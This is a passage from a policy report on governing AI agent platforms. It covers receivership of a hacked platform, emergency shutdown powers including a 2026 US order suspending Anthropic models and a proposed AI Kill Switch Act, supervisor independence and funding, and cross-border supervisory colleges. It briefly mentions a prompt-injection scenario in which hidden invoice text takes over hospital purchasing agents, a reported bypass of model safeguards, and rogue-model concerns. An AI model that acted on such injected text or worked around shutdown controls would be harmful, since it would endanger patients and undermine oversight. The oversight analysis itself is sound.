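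A bank's receiver needs capital to absorb losses and must give depositors access to their money. An agent platform's receiver would have to secure different things, because the platform's customers need their agents to keep working.

| What the receiver must secure | Why it matters | What the platform could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, the keys agents use to log in to other systems | Criminals may hold copies | A complete list and a tested way to replace every key |
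| User permissions | A hospital may have let one company's agent spend up to $5,000, but not a receiver's | Consent in advance to a temporary transfer |
| Stored agent memory, including unfinished tasks | Without it, an agent may order the same drug twice | Clean backups that another system can read |
| Model access | The developer may cut off a platform that cannot pay | A contract that continues for a fixed period after a takeover |
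| Computing power | Agents stop when the cloud company does | Cash or prepaid capacity |

If the computing and model access needed for essential services cost $500,000 a day, a two-week reserve would be $7 million. Like the FDIC's credit line, it would provide time to repair the platform or move its customers.

Bank resolution starts when a company runs out of money or is about to. A compromised platform might have plenty of money, so a law for agents would also need to allow intervention when there is a serious threat to an essential service that the platform cannot or will not control. The FDIC expects to rely on a failed bank's own staff and computers, but if criminals controlled a platform's computers, the receiver would need clean ones elsewhere.

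### A compromised platform, hour by hour

Suppose a platform runs agents that order drugs, book appointments and issue refunds for 400 hospitals and 3,000 retailers in the United States and the EU. The platform uses another company's model and runs on rented computers. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, criminals steal the keys the agents use to log in to customers' systems. The hours in the table count from the theft.

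| Hour | Decision | Who could take it in the US | Who could take it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel the stolen keys | The platform; customers for their own systems | The same |
| 3 | Force a hesitant platform to stop | No official with a power clearly meant for this | A national cyber security or data protection authority, under certain conditions |
| 6 | Stop refunds but keep drug orders moving | The platform and hospitals, by agreement | The same; an authority could restrict the agents but has no clear power to make them keep working |
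| 12 | Prevent the developer from cutting off the model | A court, if the contract supports it | A national court, on the same basis |
| 30 | Take control when the platform runs out of cash | A bankruptcy court, after a filing | A national insolvency court |
| 72 | Allow a restart | The platform and its customers | The same, unless an authority's order is still in force |

In the first hour, a retailer reports that refunds are going to strangers. The platform's managers fear lawsuits from customers and are still arguing at hour 3 about whether to cancel the stolen keys, which a well-run platform would have done immediately.

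In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency can help the company and warn others, but its emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies. The FBI can ask a judge for a warrant to seize the criminals' servers. The Commerce Department could try an export order against the model, but this would be legally doubtful and might cut off many customers with no connection to the platform.

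European authorities have more options. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, the authority in the country where the platform has its main European base can give it binding instructions to contain an incident. This applies only if the directive covers the platform, for example as a cloud or managed IT service. A data protection authority can also temporarily ban the platform from processing personal data. Italy's authority did this to ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. The AI Office's power to have a model withdrawn does not suit this case well because the model is working normally.

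A full stop at hour 6 could disrupt care at the hospitals, although most retailers could live with a day of delayed refunds. If 100 of the hospitals have no other working way to order drugs, and each places 60 orders a day, a full stop would hold up 6,000 orders a day. It would also interrupt agents partway through their tasks. If an agent had cancelled a patient's appointment in order to move it, the patient would be left with no appointment, and the hospital might not notice until Monday.

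A better order would halt refunds and payments to new accounts, give the hospitals' agents new keys, and have a pharmacist approve each drug order. In the United States, it is not clear that anyone could impose this order on an unwilling platform.

At hour 12 the model's developer worries that the criminals will attack it next and wants to disconnect the platform. By hour 30, retailers have stopped paying and the cloud company is demanding payment in advance. If the platform filed for bankruptcy, American law would stop most creditors from collecting debts and most suppliers from cancelling contracts merely because of the filing. But the court would be concerned mainly with the creditors. It would have no general duty to put hospitals first, and no public fund to keep their agents running. Because the platform is not a financial company, neither orderly liquidation nor the EU's rules on bank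 resolution would apply.

A dedicated agency could fill much of this gap if it had staff on duty at all hours. It could give the first order and appoint a receiver from a list of approved companies. A council would have to let its chair or a single member give the first order and then ask the others to confirm it within a day or two. An AI institute could then check whether the agents were safe to restart.

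### How the US slowed model releases in 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter ordering that no foreign national use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models without a licence, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide.

Older Anthropic models stayed available, which gave many customers a fallback. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to find every internal tool and autonomous agent that might still be calling the suspended models, and to check any replacement before switching. A hospital could hardly do that within hours unless it already had a list of its agents.

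The letter relied on export control law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often done this for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreign nationals from all countries. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology.

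Someone who queries a model receives an answer, not the model's weights, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Commerce has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Its best argument that something is exported is that rivals can use a model's answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this a stretch, while *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but the export statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary court review, which makes such a challenge harder.

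The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. An official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

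Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's July test makes the government's general worry about these models look more reasonable in hindsight. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber filters, so the test is weak evidence about whether Fable's safeguards were adequate in June.

The complaint that the order was arbitrary is stronger, because it does not depend on who was right about the flaw. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" and notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, which added to suspicion that officials had singled it out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of risk. But S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was needed.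 Commerce partly reversed the order after about two and a half weeks. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that both models were due to return.

The government pressured OpenAI less formally, asking it to limit access to GPT-5.6, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). No legal order to OpenAI is publicly known. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made significant changes before releasing the model, and that both companies called the government's moves excessive.

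An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show models to the government before release. Kessler said in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme, which makes it sound less voluntary. The details were still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Limits on emergency powers

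The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Congressman Ted Lieu introduced with a Republican colleague, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu argues that clear authority would be better than making Commerce "awkwardly" invoke an export law, according to his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. The bill was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported. The table compares the bill with the June order and bank liquidation.

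| Safeguard | Bank liquidation | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Default or danger of default, with serious effects on stability | National security, without details | A listed incident has occurred outside testing |
| Time limit | Three years, with two possible one-year extensions | None announced | None |
| Court review | Within 24 hours, before the takeover, if directors object | Limited by the export statute | Appeals court, if the company files within 60 days |
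| Compensation | Creditors get at least what ordinary liquidation would have paid | None | None |
| Advance plans | Required of the largest banks | None required | Companies must be able to shut systems down |

Homeland Security would have to show that an incident had already happened. In the platform scenario, the loss might stay below the bill's $100 million threshold for days, so the department would probably have to argue that the agents were pursuing a goal that neither their developer nor their operator intended. The bill would also apply only if the platform had at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a covered AI system, so a smaller platform could fall outside the bill even if many hospitals relied on it.

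The bill's graduated measures are more useful. Before writing its rules, the department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system, disable one ability, or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

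British MPs have proposed similar powers over data centres. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment that would require operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would give as much notice as possible, and an operator could go to the High Court. The government had not endorsed the plan. Alex Sobel, the MP behind it, called the power a last resort in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The power would have to be a last resort because closing a data centre could also cut off hospital records unrelated to AI.

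A law for agents could combine the best of these safeguards. An official could restrict a platform for 72 hours on written evidence of a serious threat to a listed service. Any extension would need a judge's approval and would last at most 30 days. The order would have to include what the platform must do to have it lifted and how hospitals would manage until then.

Compensation should depend on fault. A platform that ignored known security flaws should bear its own losses, but the public should pay a healthy cloud company that the government orders to keep serving hospitals. If a court later finds an order unjustified, compensation should come from a separate fund, because officials who had to pay from their own agency's budget might hesitate too long in an emergency.

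### When the power itself is the danger

The best argument against emergency power is that a government could use it on its enemies. It could switch off the agents of a company that had criticised the president, or threaten to, and keep the evidence secret on grounds of national security. The threat would grow as the economy came to depend more on agents. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights should include protections for free speech, even though it is unclear whether the weights count as speech. A shutdown system would also attract attackers, who could stop thousands of services at once by sending a false order.

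The technical danger is easier to reduce. Two people at the platform could be required to confirm that an order is real, and the equipment could be designed to restrict one group of customers at a time. Political abuse is harder to prevent, but it is possible even without a new law, since the June order shows that an American government can already withdraw a model with a private letter. A good statute would at least force the government to give its reasons to a judge.

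This reply works only if the new procedure replaces the old one. Lieu's bill would leave export law as it is, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could avoid it by sending another letter. Congress would have to bar the administration from using export controls to shut down a model for domestic users unless it follows the new procedure.

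## Who would control the supervisor and pay for it

Suppose the supervisor's analysts find that one model schedules 40% of a country's hospital appointments. The model has never failed, and the government has promised voters that AI will make hospitals cheaper. The analysts want to publish a warning that would cost hospitals money and might lower the developer's share price. The head of their agency owes the job to a minister who would prefer that the agency not publish it.

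Financial supervisors have the same problem. As the Congressional Research Service notes, acting on a threat usually means imposing costs on an industry, which is politically difficult while the threat is still abstract. In 2013 the OFR published a study of the risks that asset managers posed to financial stability. The industry and its allies in Congress reacted with rage, according to *Right Wing Animus for Public Data* (2026), a newsletter from the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation. The FSOC never designated an asset manager.

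Governments often protect such bodies by appointing their heads for fixed terms, or by giving the bodies funding that legislators do not vote on every year. But a protected supervisor can be wrong. If the hospitals could switch to another model within an hour, the warning would waste their money, and voters could do little about the official who issued it. When legislators make an official hard to dismiss, they therefore usually ask that official to explain decisions more fully.

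### Who could silence the three financial bodies

| | FSOC | ESRB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | US Treasury secretary | President of the ECB | A member of the plenary, chosen by the others |
| Who can end the chair's time in office | The US president, at any time | The EU's Court of Justice, on narrow grounds | The plenary, by not renewing a three-year term |
| Who pays | Large banks, through the OFR | The ECB | Mainly the Bank for International Settlements |
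| Reports to | Congress | European Parliament and Council of the EU | G20 |
| Easiest way to silence it | The chair keeps a subject off the agenda | Just over a third of the votes keep a warning confidential | One determined member holds up a report |

The Treasury secretary, who chairs the FSOC, can narrow what it discusses without censoring anyone. Climate change was a major subject for the council under Janet Yellen, but in September 2025 Scott Bessent's council disbanded its two climate committees. People disagree about whether climate change belongs on the council's agenda, but a future secretary could drop AI agents just as easily. The secretary also decides which parts of the minutes to black out.

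Other members can take their concerns to Congress without going through the chair. Each year, every voting member must tell Congress whether the government and the industry are taking all reasonable steps to protect financial stability and, if not, what they should do. However, the Congressional Research Service found no notable open resistance to a Treasury secretary. That could be because the members cooperate well, or simply because the president chooses the heads of the member agencies.

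The council's budget for fiscal 2027 is $9,337,069, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). This covers its office in the Treasury and the office of its insurance expert. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for nine, though member agencies can also lend the council staff.

The ESRB's chair is much harder to remove. The chair is the ECB's president, who serves a single eight-year term that the Court of Justice can cut short only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2010 compromise, legislators first gave the president the chair for five years because of the ECB post's credibility, and they also wanted stronger accountability. A later amendment made the arrangement permanent. Before taking office, the chair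 must explain at a public hearing how they intend to do the job. According to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, the chair also attends a yearly hearing in Parliament, separate from its hearings on monetary policy.

The ESRB depends heavily on the ECB, which supplies its secretariat. According to Parltrack, when some people proposed giving the ESRB more autonomy, the ECB replied that too much would be incompatible with the ESRB's reliance on the ECB's reputation and expertise. That is a reasonable defence, but a board in this position may hesitate to warn that the ECB's own interest rates are pushing up house prices. If all 37 voting members take part, 13 can also block publication of a warning.

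Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB, and many FSB staff are on loan from member authorities and will return to them. A member that dislikes a report can withhold consent until the others soften the text. The chair has more freedom to speak, as Andrew Bailey's letter on frontier models showed.

Of the three, the ESRB is the best protected from any one government. An AI supervisor could not easily copy it, because the ESRB relies on the ECB's legal independence and reputation, and no institution in AI has the equivalent.

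### What the Supreme Court decided in June

In the United States, Congress used to protect regulators by letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The law that created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914 limited those reasons to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats without accusing them of any of these, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

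In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the protection by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, and the president must be free to dismiss them. The Court overruled whatever remained of a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. The majority also argued that presidential control makes government more accountable, because voters then know whom to blame when an agency uses its power badly.

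The three dissenting justices answered that Congress had created independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution has no provision on removing their officials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The Court did not fully define executive power, but it gave three examples from the commission's work: writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing on the government's behalf. An AI agency that set standards for agent platforms and fined those that broke them would clearly be using executive power. The president could therefore remove its heads at will, whatever the statute said about their terms.

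The ruling also weakens the bodies that people have proposed as models for such an agency. Critics say a president could use it against FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). The ruling probably lets the president dismiss nine of the FSOC's ten voting members at will, though the Court decided only the Federal Trade Commission's case.

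The tenth is the chair of the Federal Reserve. In a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court held by five votes to four that the president may remove a Federal Reserve governor only for cause, and only after notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the history of the first two national banks, which date from the country's early decades and also had considerable independence from the president. An AI agency has no comparable predecessor to support the same argument. The Federal Reserve is the only exception so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

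Putting the AI supervisor inside the Federal Reserve to give it the same protection would be risky for both. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble those early banks to keep its exemption, and supervising hospital software would weaken that resemblance.

Congress may have more room to protect the independence of bodies that only investigate and inform. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and it cited an earlier case that treated investigative and informative powers as an aid to legislating. An office that mapped dependence on AI models and reported to Congress might therefore keep protection against dismissal. That protection would be harder to defend if the office had to sue companies for their data, because the Court treats the choice to sue as executive. Congress could avoid this problem by having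 the AI agency compel the data and requiring it to give the office a copy.

### Promises and voting rules

Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members of an AI commission only for cause. Breaking the promise would attract attention and might make senators less willing to confirm a replacement. But Sunstein acknowledges that nobody could enforce it. A dismissed commissioner would have no valid statute to rely on, and the next president would not have made the promise.

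A published regulation might bind a president slightly more. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that a regulation protecting the Watergate special prosecutor's independence bound the Nixon administration as long as it remained in force. A president who wanted to dismiss a commissioner could repeal such a regulation first, but would have to do so publicly. Whether this approach would survive *Slaughter* is uncertain.

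Congress can also make it harder for one party to use the agency alone. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for the agency to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to issue an order. The president's party would need at least one vote from outside the party. If the president dismissed both opposition members, the remaining three could not issue an order until the Senate confirmed another member.

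That would discourage a purge but could leave the country without a working supervisor when criminals seized a platform. The four-vote rule should therefore apply to lasting decisions, such as ending a platform's designation. A single official could still issue a 72-hour emergency order.

In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Congress can ask the same question before creating an AI agency. It should grant only the powers it would trust a president of the other party to direct.

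### Three sources of money

If Congress votes on the agency's budget every year, elected representatives can cut a wasteful programme or expand a useful one. They can also punish the agency for an unwelcome warning, or close most of it by failing to agree on a budget. During the 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, the SEC kept fewer than a tenth of its staff at work, and an AI supervisor with so few of its staff working could hardly monitor a population of agents.

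A levy on the supervised companies continues unless someone changes the law. Sunstein mentions this option for an AI commission without settling on it. The danger is that the supervisor could come to depend on a large payer. Before 2008, Washington Mutual supplied roughly an eighth of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks. The office did little about the bank's reckless mortgage lending, and the bank's collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The fee was probably only one reason for the office's leniency, but the office had cause to fear losing the bank to another regulator.

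The OFR's levy deals with this better. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets must together cover all the office's expenses, so if one stops paying, the others pay more. The Treasury, the OFR's parent department, could still shrink the office, because the director sets its budget in consultation with the Treasury secretary.

Central bank income can give a supervisor the most independence from legislators, and it works well enough for the ESRB and the FSB, which are small. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the Federal Reserve funds up to a cap, shows the limits of this arrangement. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter, and that July Congress cut the cap by almost half. Such funding offers little protection when the agency's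 head must request it and the president can choose a head who will not.

The best way to fund a supervisor for agents would probably be a levy whose total Congress fixes for five years, with a minimum share for collecting data. For example, a $120 million budget might reserve $40 million for the register of which services run on which models. Congress could still reduce this funding, but only by passing a law. Spreading the levy across developers, platforms and cloud companies would make the supervisor less dependent on any one of them.

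### How the supervisor would answer for its work

A published risk report is only useful if readers can see which risks matter most. The FSOC's annual reports run to hundreds of pages and repeat many of the same topics. Its 2022 report discussed the danger of rising interest rates in a box on page 38, but regulators took no public action before rising rates helped bring down several large banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, the following spring. An AI supervisor should rank perhaps five risks, name the authority that can reduce each one, and report a year later on what that authority did.

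Legislators can question officials about such a report at hearings, but congressional committees have not always held the FSOC's yearly hearing, and they rarely called the OFR's director between 2011 and 2024. The director's testimony is unusually well protected, because the U.S. Code bars any other official from requiring to see it in advance. This would help a director who wanted to contradict the Treasury, but the law does not protect the director from dismissal afterwards, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022. Requiring the head of an AI supervisor to publish a yearly statement, even if nobody holds a hearing, would be a cheap improvement.

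Courts can correct a supervisor that oversteps more easily than one that fails to act. MetLife could sue over its designation, but a patient who missed an operation could hardly have sued the supervisor beforehand for failing to publish a warning. Outside auditors can look for failures to act, as the inspectors general did when they found that the FSOC's designations committee had stopped meeting. An auditor that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, is safer for this purpose than an inspector whom the president can dismiss.

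### Publishing warnings without helping attackers

Suppose the supervisor learns that hidden text in an invoice can take over the purchasing agents at 200 hospitals. Publishing the method and the hospitals' names would give criminals a list of targets, but if the supervisor tells nobody, the hospitals cannot protect themselves and the public cannot judge whether the supervisor acted competently.

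Sunstein proposes that an AI commission report on risks within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions. This is a sensible start, but it lets the commission decide what the public may read. Secrecy can help protect a hospital, but it can also shield a weak decision from scrutiny. When the FSOC lifted Prudential's designation, it redacted so much of its explanation that the Congressional Research Service found the decision difficult to evaluate.

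The European Union has a partial solution for overseeing confidential warnings. The chair of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) must meet the leaders of the European Parliament's economic committee behind closed doors at least twice a year. This lets a few legislators ask about a warning without making it public, though they cannot tell voters what they learned.

Security researchers often handle software flaws by telling the maker privately and publishing after a deadline, commonly 90 days. The supervisor could likewise tell the developer and the 200 hospitals immediately, and tell the public that it had found a serious weakness in purchasing agents. It would publish a full account, without the hospitals' names, once the developer had repaired the agents or after 90 days. If the flaw was still dangerous, a judge or a small committee of legislators could extend the delay. The supervisor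 should not make that decision alone, because the full account might show that it had ignored the flaw for months.

### Staff who move to and from the laboratories

Many of the people best able to test agents work for the companies that the supervisor would oversee. An engineer who joins from a laboratory might still own $2 million of its shares, and would lose $200,000 if an order from the supervisor lowered the share price by 10%. American law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, but an engineer who couldn't work on matters involving the largest laboratory would be of limited use. The supervisor should require new staff to sell such shares, and still keep them off decisions about their former employer for a year or two.

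Leaving is harder to regulate. The OFR's one-year ban covers paid advice as well as employment, and applies to every financial company, including those that never report to the office. A ban on working anywhere in AI would be much harsher on a model tester, whose skills have fewer uses elsewhere. A fairer rule would cover only the companies the tester had examined and any rival that could profit from those companies' secrets. That could still rule out most likely employers, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. The supervisor should therefore pay the tester's salary during the ban. If ten testers earning $300,000 left each year, this would cost $3 million, or 2.5% of a $120 million budget.

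## How supervisors in different countries would share the work

Suppose a bank in Singapore uses an agent platform based in Dublin, and the platform runs on a model made in California. A new American agency could give orders to the developer, and European authorities to the platform. Singapore's supervisor could give orders only to the bank, which cannot repair a fault in the model or the platform. Bank supervisors have had half a century to work out how to divide responsibility for banks that operate across borders.

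### Home and host supervisors

In June 1974 German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne, at the end of the German business day. Its trading partners had already paid it in marks and were still waiting for dollars in New York. Within months, central bank governors from the largest Western economies set up what became the Basel Committee. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* traces the rules on sharing supervision to a 1975 committee paper later known as the Concordat.

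The Concordat distinguishes the home supervisor, in the country where a bank is based, from host supervisors, in the other countries where it operates. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's summary of the 1983 version, the home supervisor oversees the whole group and each host oversees the parts in its own territory. The Basel Committee's *Principles for the supervision of banks' foreign establishments* (1983) explains that supervisors cannot be sure a bank is sound unless they can examine all its business worldwide. Otherwise a bank could look healthy in every country by moving its bad loans to places no supervisor examined.

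No supervisor had that full view of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. It had offices in about 70 countries. In the late 1980s several supervisors formed a group to watch it together, but the group did not uncover the fraud that was hiding enormous losses. Authorities closed the bank in July 1991.

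A year later the committee tightened the rules in its *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992). A capable home authority must supervise each group as a whole, and both the home and host authorities must consent before a bank opens a foreign office. A host authority that finds the home supervision inadequate can restrict the bank or keep it out. BCCI is good evidence that meetings between supervisors cannot replace an authority responsible for the whole group.

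Iceland's banks had a home supervisor, but the country was too small to bail them out. By 2008 the three largest had assets of roughly ten times Iceland's yearly economic output. One of them, Landsbanki, collected savings online from about 400,000 people in Britain and the Netherlands through branches. Because branches are legally part of the parent bank, Iceland was responsible for most of their supervision and for the basic deposit insurance.

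When all three banks failed that October, Iceland moved domestic deposits into new banks that stayed open and left foreign deposits in the failed ones. Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law. The British and Dutch governments compensated savers, then argued with Iceland for years about repayment. Better inspections alone would not have solved the problem, because Iceland could not have afforded to rescue everyone. A host country also has to consider whom the home country would protect first.

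### How a supervisory college works

A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities that oversee different parts of one bank. EU law requires colleges for banking groups with subsidiaries in several member states. Elsewhere, most are based on voluntary agreements.

| | EU banking college | Voluntary college |
|---|---|---|
| Who convenes it | The group's lead supervisor, which has a legal duty to do so | The home supervisor |
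| Who joins | Supervisors of subsidiaries and important branches, and the European Banking Authority; outsiders if they can protect secrets equally well | The hosts that the home supervisor invites, often in a small core group and a larger outer one |
| What members share | Risk assessments and whatever else the others need for their work | What national laws and written understandings allow |
| What they decide jointly | Extra capital and liquidity requirements, among other things | Usually nothing binding, though they may plan inspections together |
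| How disputes end | The European Banking Authority can impose a decision | Each authority does what it thinks best |

Suppose a bank's lead supervisor thinks the bank's Hungarian subsidiary needs capital of 11%, while Hungary's central bank wants 13%. They have four months to agree. If either refers the dispute to the European Banking Authority in that time, the Authority has a month to decide and both must comply, whereas in a voluntary college of supervisors nobody could make Hungary accept 11%. If neither refers it, the lead supervisor sets the requirement for the group and Hungary's central bank sets it for the subsidiary.

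The largest banks also have crisis management groups, which the FSB's members agreed to set up in 2011. These groups include central banks, finance ministries and resolution authorities as well as supervisors. Each group plans how it would handle its bank's failure and agrees in advance what information its members would exchange.

Swiss authorities had prepared such a plan for Credit Suisse with their British and American counterparts. When the bank was about to fail in March 2023, Switzerland instead used emergency law to arrange its sale to UBS. The FSB later judged that the plan would have been workable. A crisis group can therefore prepare a workable plan but cannot make the home country use it.

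### One platform in three countries

In the opening example, the United States is the model's home country and Ireland is the platform's. Singapore is the host country in the supervisory sense, although an engineer would say that Ireland "hosts" the platform because the computers are there. Suppose the bank's agents check payments for fraud and release 50,000 a day.

| Country | Main authorities | What they could find out | What they would lack |
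|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commerce Department, including its testing centre, CAISI; California's emergency services office | Test results and planned updates, if the developer cooperates; some grave incidents | Which foreign services would stop if the model did |
| Ireland | Data Protection Commission and other national regulators; the EU AI Office for the model | Some of the platform's faults and records, within each authority's remit | Whether the bank in Singapore has a working fallback |
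| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | How the bank uses the agents and what its fallback is | What caused a fault, and how many others would need the same fallback |

Reporting rules would not fill these gaps. Singaporean banks must tell MAS about a serious technology incident within an hour of discovering it, but nothing obliges MAS to tell Dublin. The reporting rules in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, cover four categories of risk, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. These categories concern dangers such as catastrophic harm and loss of control, so a bad update that only delayed payments in Singapore would probably go unreported under that law.

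The three countries would all want a fault repaired, and could cooperate easily until backup capacity ran short. Suppose criminals find a way to take over the agents, and the platform has to switch to a backup model that can handle 60% of its normal work. European customers account for half of the normal work. If the Irish authority insists on restoring all of them first, the backup can do only a fifth of the work for customers elsewhere. Ireland would be favouring European customers much as Iceland favoured domestic depositors over foreign ones in 2008. Singapore would prefer to share the capacity equally among essential services.

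American officials might instead want the model offline everywhere, immediately and without explanation. Anthropic received the June order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, which was 5:21 on Saturday morning in Singapore. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the American government then decided who would get access back first, authorising release to specific trusted partners before the general return. At a July dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised, participants said that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

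A college for this platform should probably have a European chair, because the platform holds the list of customers and can see which agents are connected. The American testing centre and MAS would be permanent members. They would agree beforehand how to divide scarce backup capacity, how much notice to give before withdrawing a model if it is safe to wait, and whom to call at night. A crisis group could rehearse the plan each year with the platform and its largest customers.

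The college would be voluntary, because no authority above Ireland, Singapore and the United States could settle a dispute. But MAS could enforce part of the agreement by forbidding the bank it supervises to use the platform for payments unless the contract guaranteed a share of the backup capacity. The 1992 standards similarly let a host country turn away a badly supervised bank. This would work less well for a country whose banks had no other supplier.

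### Who could convene the colleges

Someone would have to decide which platforms need a college and write the common rules. The network of AI institutes is an obvious candidate because its ten members include the United States, the EU and Singapore. The others are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a technical forum that would work on research, testing and guidance and include more countries. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

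The network still focuses on testing. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members met in Seoul in July and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. They plan to work on agents' abilities next. Singapore's institute has also written about testing whole AI systems as well as models, which is closer to what a college would need. The network could usefully run joint exercises on a platform, but its stated mission does not include supervising companies or handling incidents.

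The FSB could encourage colleges of supervisors for AI suppliers to banks, though Ireland has no FSB seat and would depend on the ECB and the European Commission to represent it. A separate board could copy the FSB's methods and extend beyond finance by including AI, health and energy authorities, but the United States has no agency overseeing agent platforms that could join.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) compares the FSB with five other bodies, including those for civil aviation, nuclear energy and climate science. It concludes that governments should focus less on which body to copy and more on which functions AI governance needs. The four it lists are managing global risks, spreading common standards, building scientific agreement and widening access to the technology. This sensible advice suggests leaving the science of testing to the network while supervisors run the colleges.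 Microsoft also wants compatible national rules, which would lower its own costs as well as everyone else's.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for a new body. Two Microsoft employees helped write the paper. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify that a country's regulation of AI met a minimum standard. The organization would normally leave national regulators to supervise companies, so it would need to see fewer of the companies' secrets. It could also monitor companies for poorer countries that asked it to.

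Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to write these bans into its own law to be certified. Governments normally have to act together to punish a rule-breaker, but this punishment would be automatic unless they acted together to prevent it.

Aviation already works a little like this. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but could not add new ones until the rating was restored in September 2023. The restriction applied even to airlines that might have been safe, which gave them a reason to press their government to improve its oversight.

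The threat would be much less convincing against the countries that matter most. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A country that refused AI from both would have to rely on suppliers that share the remaining 10%. MAS would also learn from certification that American regulators were competent, but not that a risky update was due that night. Certification would help agent supervision more if countries had to join the relevant colleges to be certified.

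### The Manchester Compact

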